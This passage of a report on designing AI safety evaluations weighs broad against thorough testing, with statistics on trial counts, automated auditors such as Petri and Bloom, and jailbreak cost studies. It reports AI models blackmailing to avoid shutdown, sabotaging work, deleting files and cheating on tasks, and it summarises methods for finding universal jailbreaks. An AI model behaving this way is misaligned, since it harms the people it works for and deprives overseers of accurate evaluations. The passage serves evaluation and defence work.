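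The total number of people required is modest. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If governments wanted similar assessments of ten developers in four risk areas, twice a year, the 80 assessments would take about 2,240 person-weeks, or a year's work for roughly 49 full-time people. At an assumed $500,000 per person a year, including overheads, they would cost about $25 million, around a third of what METR raised in six months. But METR needed unusually good access for its assessment, and its answer was still uncertain by more than a factor of two. The budget also excludes new test suites, laboratory studies and most of the computing power.

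## Choosing between many tests and thorough ones

Evaluators with a fixed budget can test many kinds of use lightly or a few heavily. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials drawn at random from everything people do with its model. If all 3,000 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the average harm rate, at 95% confidence. But a kind of use that makes up 0.1% of the total gets only about three of those trials. With three clean trials, the upper bound for that use is 63%, because a model that causes harm 63% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all three.

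How much this matters depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. For accidents in ordinary use, the average harm rate is a reasonable measure, and even a 63% rate in such a small category adds only 0.06 percentage points to it. But attackers look for the category where the safeguards are weakest, even if it is rare in ordinary traffic. A claim about misuse therefore needs a separate limit for each category.

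Separate limits are expensive. Suppose there are 100 categories and the developer wants to show that the harm rate is below 0.1% in every one. With 2,995 clean trials per category, each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so if all 100 categories had rates just above 0.1%, about five would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all the limits together, the developer can divide the 5% equally, which leaves 0.05% for each category:

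*n* = ln 0.0005 / ln 0.999 ≈ 7,600 trials per category

That is 760,000 trials, about 250 times the original budget. Most of the increase comes from testing 100 categories separately, because requiring joint confidence multiplies the total by only about 2.5.

Extra trials in a single category also bring diminishing returns. The first 30 clean trials lower the upper limit on its harm rate from 100% to about 10%, and the next 270 lower it to 1%. Getting to 0.1% takes another 2,700, enough to give 90 untested categories 30 trials each.

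### Dividing the trials

A developer that wants the most precise estimate of the overall harm rate should not simply copy the mix of real use. It should also give more trials to categories where the results vary more:

trials in a category ∝ share of use × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the harm rate in the category, and the square root measures how much the results vary from trial to trial. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation.

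Suppose 90% of use is short chats with a harm rate of 0.01%, and 10% is agent tasks with a harm rate of 1%. The formula gives agent tasks slightly more than half of the trials. With 10,000 trials, the typical error of the estimate falls from 0.033 percentage points to 0.019, which would otherwise require three times as many trials. If costs differ, the developer also divides each category's share by the square root of its cost per trial. If an agent run costs 100 times as much as a chat, agent tasks should get about a tenth of the trials, which still takes about 92% of the money.

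The weakness of this rule is that using it requires knowing the harm rates the test is meant to find. If a small pilot finds no harm in a category, the estimated variability is zero and the formula assigns no further trials to that category, even though the developer still knows very little about it.

A safety claim that rests on clean results needs a different rule. The developer then wants the lowest possible upper limit on total harm, which is approximately

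3 × the largest value of (share of use × severity / number of trials) in any category

A category's importance is its share of use times the severity of the harm. When no test finds a failure, the worst case still consistent with the results is that all the harm comes from the category with the fewest trials relative to its importance. The developer therefore gets the lowest upper limit on harm by giving each category trials in proportion to its importance.

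Suppose a harmful event in the 0.1% category is 1,000 times as bad as one elsewhere. Multiplying share of use by severity then gives about 1 both for this category and for everything else combined, so the rare category should get half of the 3,000 trials instead of three. If all the trials are clean, total harm per use is at most equivalent to 0.002 ordinary harmful events. If the trials were drawn from ordinary use, the limit would be 0.63, more than 300 times as high.

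The result depends on how severe the developer judges the rare events to be. If each event in the rare category were only 100 times as bad, the category should get about 270 trials, not 1,500. If attackers choose the category, its share of ordinary use doesn't predict how often they will exploit it, so the developer should allocate the trials based on severity alone.

### A wide screen followed by deep tests

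If most categories are probably safe, an evaluator can test all of them briefly and then focus on those that show a problem. Suppose five of the 100 categories have a harm rate of 5%, the other 95 have a rate of 0.01%, and the evaluator does not know which are which. The evaluator runs 50 trials in each category, then 3,000 more in any category where at least one trial shows harm.

A dangerous category passes the screen with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 7.7%. On average, the screen flags 4.6 of the five dangerous categories and about 0.5 harmless ones. The two stages together take about 20,000 trials, compared with 300,000 for a deep test of every category. But there is a 33% chance that at least one dangerous category passes the screen.

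Grading errors raise that chance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated grader against 600 human-labelled answers. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. If the screen in the example used this grader, the visible harm rate in the dangerous categories would fall from 5% to 3.8%, and the chance of missing at least one of the five would rise to 54%.

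The false alarms would also send about 65 harmless categories to deep testing, which would remove most of the saving. The evaluator can avoid this by having people read the flagged answers, about 110 false alarms and 10 real ones. Raising the number of trials per category from 50 to 118 cuts the chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous categories to 5%, and the whole programme still takes only about 29,000 trials.

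However, the screen does not show that the categories it passes are safe enough. After 118 clean trials with this grader, a category's harm rate could still be as high as 3.3%. The screen catches the dangerous categories in this example because they fail fairly often. If their harm rate were 0.5%, it would miss each one 64% of the time. Two-stage testing can therefore find serious weaknesses with relatively few trials, but it cannot support a claim that every category has a harm rate below 0.1%.

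### Auditing with other AI models

Automated auditing lets developers screen a wide range of a model's behaviour with much less work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a "seed", a short description of what to investigate. An AI model called the auditor plans a test and talks to the target model, simulating the user and any tool responses. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another AI model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception, so that people can read the most worrying ones.

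Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. It warned that 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that the AI auditors' abilities limited the tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and had two different auditors each run every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target model.

Two runs per seed don't test a situation thoroughly. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs in some situation, two runs will miss it 81% of the time. The average scores are also hard to turn into a safety claim. Anthropic describes them as meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour.

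Rewriting the seeds and filtering out implausible auditor behaviour made the tests more realistic and reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But some models then took less unprompted action, apparently because opportunities to misbehave came later, among more routine material, and the models overlooked them. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could wrongly conclude that the models were behaving better.

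Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, is now responsible for Petri. According to Anthropic, the latest version can test a model with its real instructions and surrounding software, and the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds. Because these are public, a careful evaluator would also write private ones.

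Bloom, a related tool, tests one behaviour at a time in more depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. One AI model reads the researcher's description of a behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An AI model plays the user and the tools while the target model responds.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour.

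The researchers built tests for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and ran each one 300 times on each of 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days, whereas a team can spend months on a conventional suite. If all 300 runs were independent and showed no sign of a behaviour, they would put an upper bound of about 1% on its rate in situations like those tested. But one AI model wrote all the scenarios, so they may be too similar to count as 300 independent trials.

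To test Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual traits and compared them with unaltered versions. Bloom told the two apart for every trait except self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores. Results also depended on the auditor, the model that ran the conversations. For one trait, the gap between the altered and unaltered versions was about six points with most auditors but only about one with GPT-5, so a weak auditor could make a model look safe.

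### Catching a saboteur

Anthropic has also tested whether its full audit would catch a model trying to harm the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless models and ran a version of Petri with about 700 seeds, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

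The tool alone would have caught only one of the three. Its scores for individual transcripts nearly always reflected the sabotage, but the averages and the written summary hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 and the rest average 2. The overall average is then only 2.08. The worst transcripts in a broad audit can matter much more than the average, so somebody has to read them.

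Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging but limited evidence, since an audit that catches only 37% of such models would catch three out of three 5% of the time. These saboteurs also did not try to hide. On the other hand, the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues write that all three would have stood out easily if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones.

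Detection rates also depend on how strictly researchers define success. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on models with implanted hidden behaviours, and counts a success only if the tool's description strongly implies the real behaviour. A tool that reports only that "something seems wrong" gets no credit. This rule is sensible for measuring diagnosis, but a vague warning could still be useful in a screen if it leads people to look more closely.

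### Gray Swan's tracker

Broad testing can also cover many models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers nine risk areas with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

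| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Figures like these are useful for comparing models and deciding which need closer attention, but less useful for judging what a persistent attacker could do. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once in 24 attempts. The real chance could be higher, because attackers learn from failures, or lower, because a safeguard that stops one attempt may also stop similar ones. An attacker who got past the safeguards once would still have much left to do to build a weapon.

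*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Scores ranged from 0.8% for Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the test clearly separates good models from bad ones.

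A low score supports only a weak claim about other kinds of work. Astra's average could mean that it cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Even a model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, by the exact version of the rule of three. Repeating the same scenarios more times would not lower that limit.

The test also uses ordinary tasks, while the most important safety claims concern behaviour when the stakes are high. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about serious ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions some support for this from an August Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on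 to misbehave more seriously. That makes a high score worrying, but a model with a low score isn't necessarily safe, since it could behave well on minor tasks and badly where it has more to gain.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Each attempt is a single message, so the attempts are not independent trials. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If an evaluator had picked five participants at random, there would have been a 22% chance that none of them had broken any model. When a small team fails to break a model, the result may therefore depend more on who was on the team than on how robust the model is.

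### The cost of breaking four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison went into much more depth on one question, which was how much it would cost to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an expert chose.

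| Model | Found in 1,000 random attempts | Found in 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. With no successes in 1,500 attempts, up to 0.2% of the combinations could still work, and the researchers calculated what an attacker would probably have to spend to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the result is "not a certificate of safety". The cost also applies only to someone with FAR.AI's tools. A different calculation that allows for nearly identical attacks gives different amounts but the same ranking.

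The researchers saved money by first screening combinations on a small set of requests. Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 2.16 million trials across the four models, while the first screen, which used eight requests in each of five areas, took 240,000. Combinations that worked on at least half of the requests in an area went on to 24 new ones, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the area's full set of 72. A combination with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first screen only 2.7% of the time, so that screen probably missed few combinations this effective.

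The researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would typically cost $925 without a screen, $323 with a screen of 30 requests and $164 with a screen of eight. A short screen worked well because successful methods worked most of the time. It would be much less useful for finding a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

The grader's errors probably had a larger effect. If it missed 23.6% of successful answers on every kind of request, a method would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured rate of 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The errors are less likely to explain the clean results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because people who checked 200 of their answers found no successful attack that the grader had missed.

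Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though such attacks can be more powerful. They also did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct or would help someone cause harm. The comparison does not cover what the models do when nobody is attacking them. It also went out of date quickly, since newer versions of all four models were available by December.

FAR.AI's results support using a broad, low-effort search to decide where to test more deeply. Per attempt, the expert found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search for Grok and 26 times as many for Gemini. But both found weak safeguards in mostly the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas. This evidence comes only from models with weak safeguards. For a well-protected model, a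 random search may find nothing to guide the expert.

### When breadth matters more

The main argument for breadth is that nobody can test thoroughly for a failure they have not thought of. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in simulated settings to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four more kinds of failure, in which models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Running many more trials of the blackmail scenario would have been a poor way to find these.

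Breadth is most valuable for claims about a model's tendencies, because the evaluator usually does not know which situations will cause trouble. Evaluators could sensibly start with hundreds of varied scenarios and read the worst transcripts, then measure the most serious behaviours with many more runs. Good–Turing estimation can help them decide when to move on, because a set of scenarios that keeps revealing new kinds of failure is still too narrow. This approach will not expose a model that recognises every test and behaves well because of it, however many scenarios are included.

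Broad testing also suits claims that a model adds little to existing risk, because running the same moderate tests on many models is more informative than testing one model exhaustively. If the new model looks clearly better than the alternatives at a dangerous task, the developer needs a more thorough test, such as an uplift trial.

### When depth matters more

The argument for thorough tests is that even unsafe models can pass weak ones. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release, even though developers had presumably found those models hard to break in their own tests. Covering more areas of harm would not have helped much if the testers were less skilled or less persistent than the users.

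Thorough tests are most valuable for claims that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator can concentrate on one step that the harm requires. But the evaluator first has to check enough routes to the harm to know that none avoids that step. If there are three separate routes, the evaluator has to test each one thoroughly.

Claims about safeguards need both many tests and thorough ones, because an attacker can choose any area and then spend a long time on it. The evaluator should search broadly for the weakest point and give skilled attackers enough time to exploit it. After the developer fixes that point, the broad search has to start again, since a different point will now be the weakest and the fix may have weakened something else. For example, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, while in every other area it found at least as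 many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

The choice also depends on how close a model is to a danger threshold. If a model fails cheap tests of every dangerous skill by a wide margin, its developer can reasonably spend most of the testing budget on breadth. Near a threshold, answering one question can take a large part of the budget, as METR's eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic did. The developer still has to keep some money for the areas where the last screen found nothing, because the new model may have changed there too.
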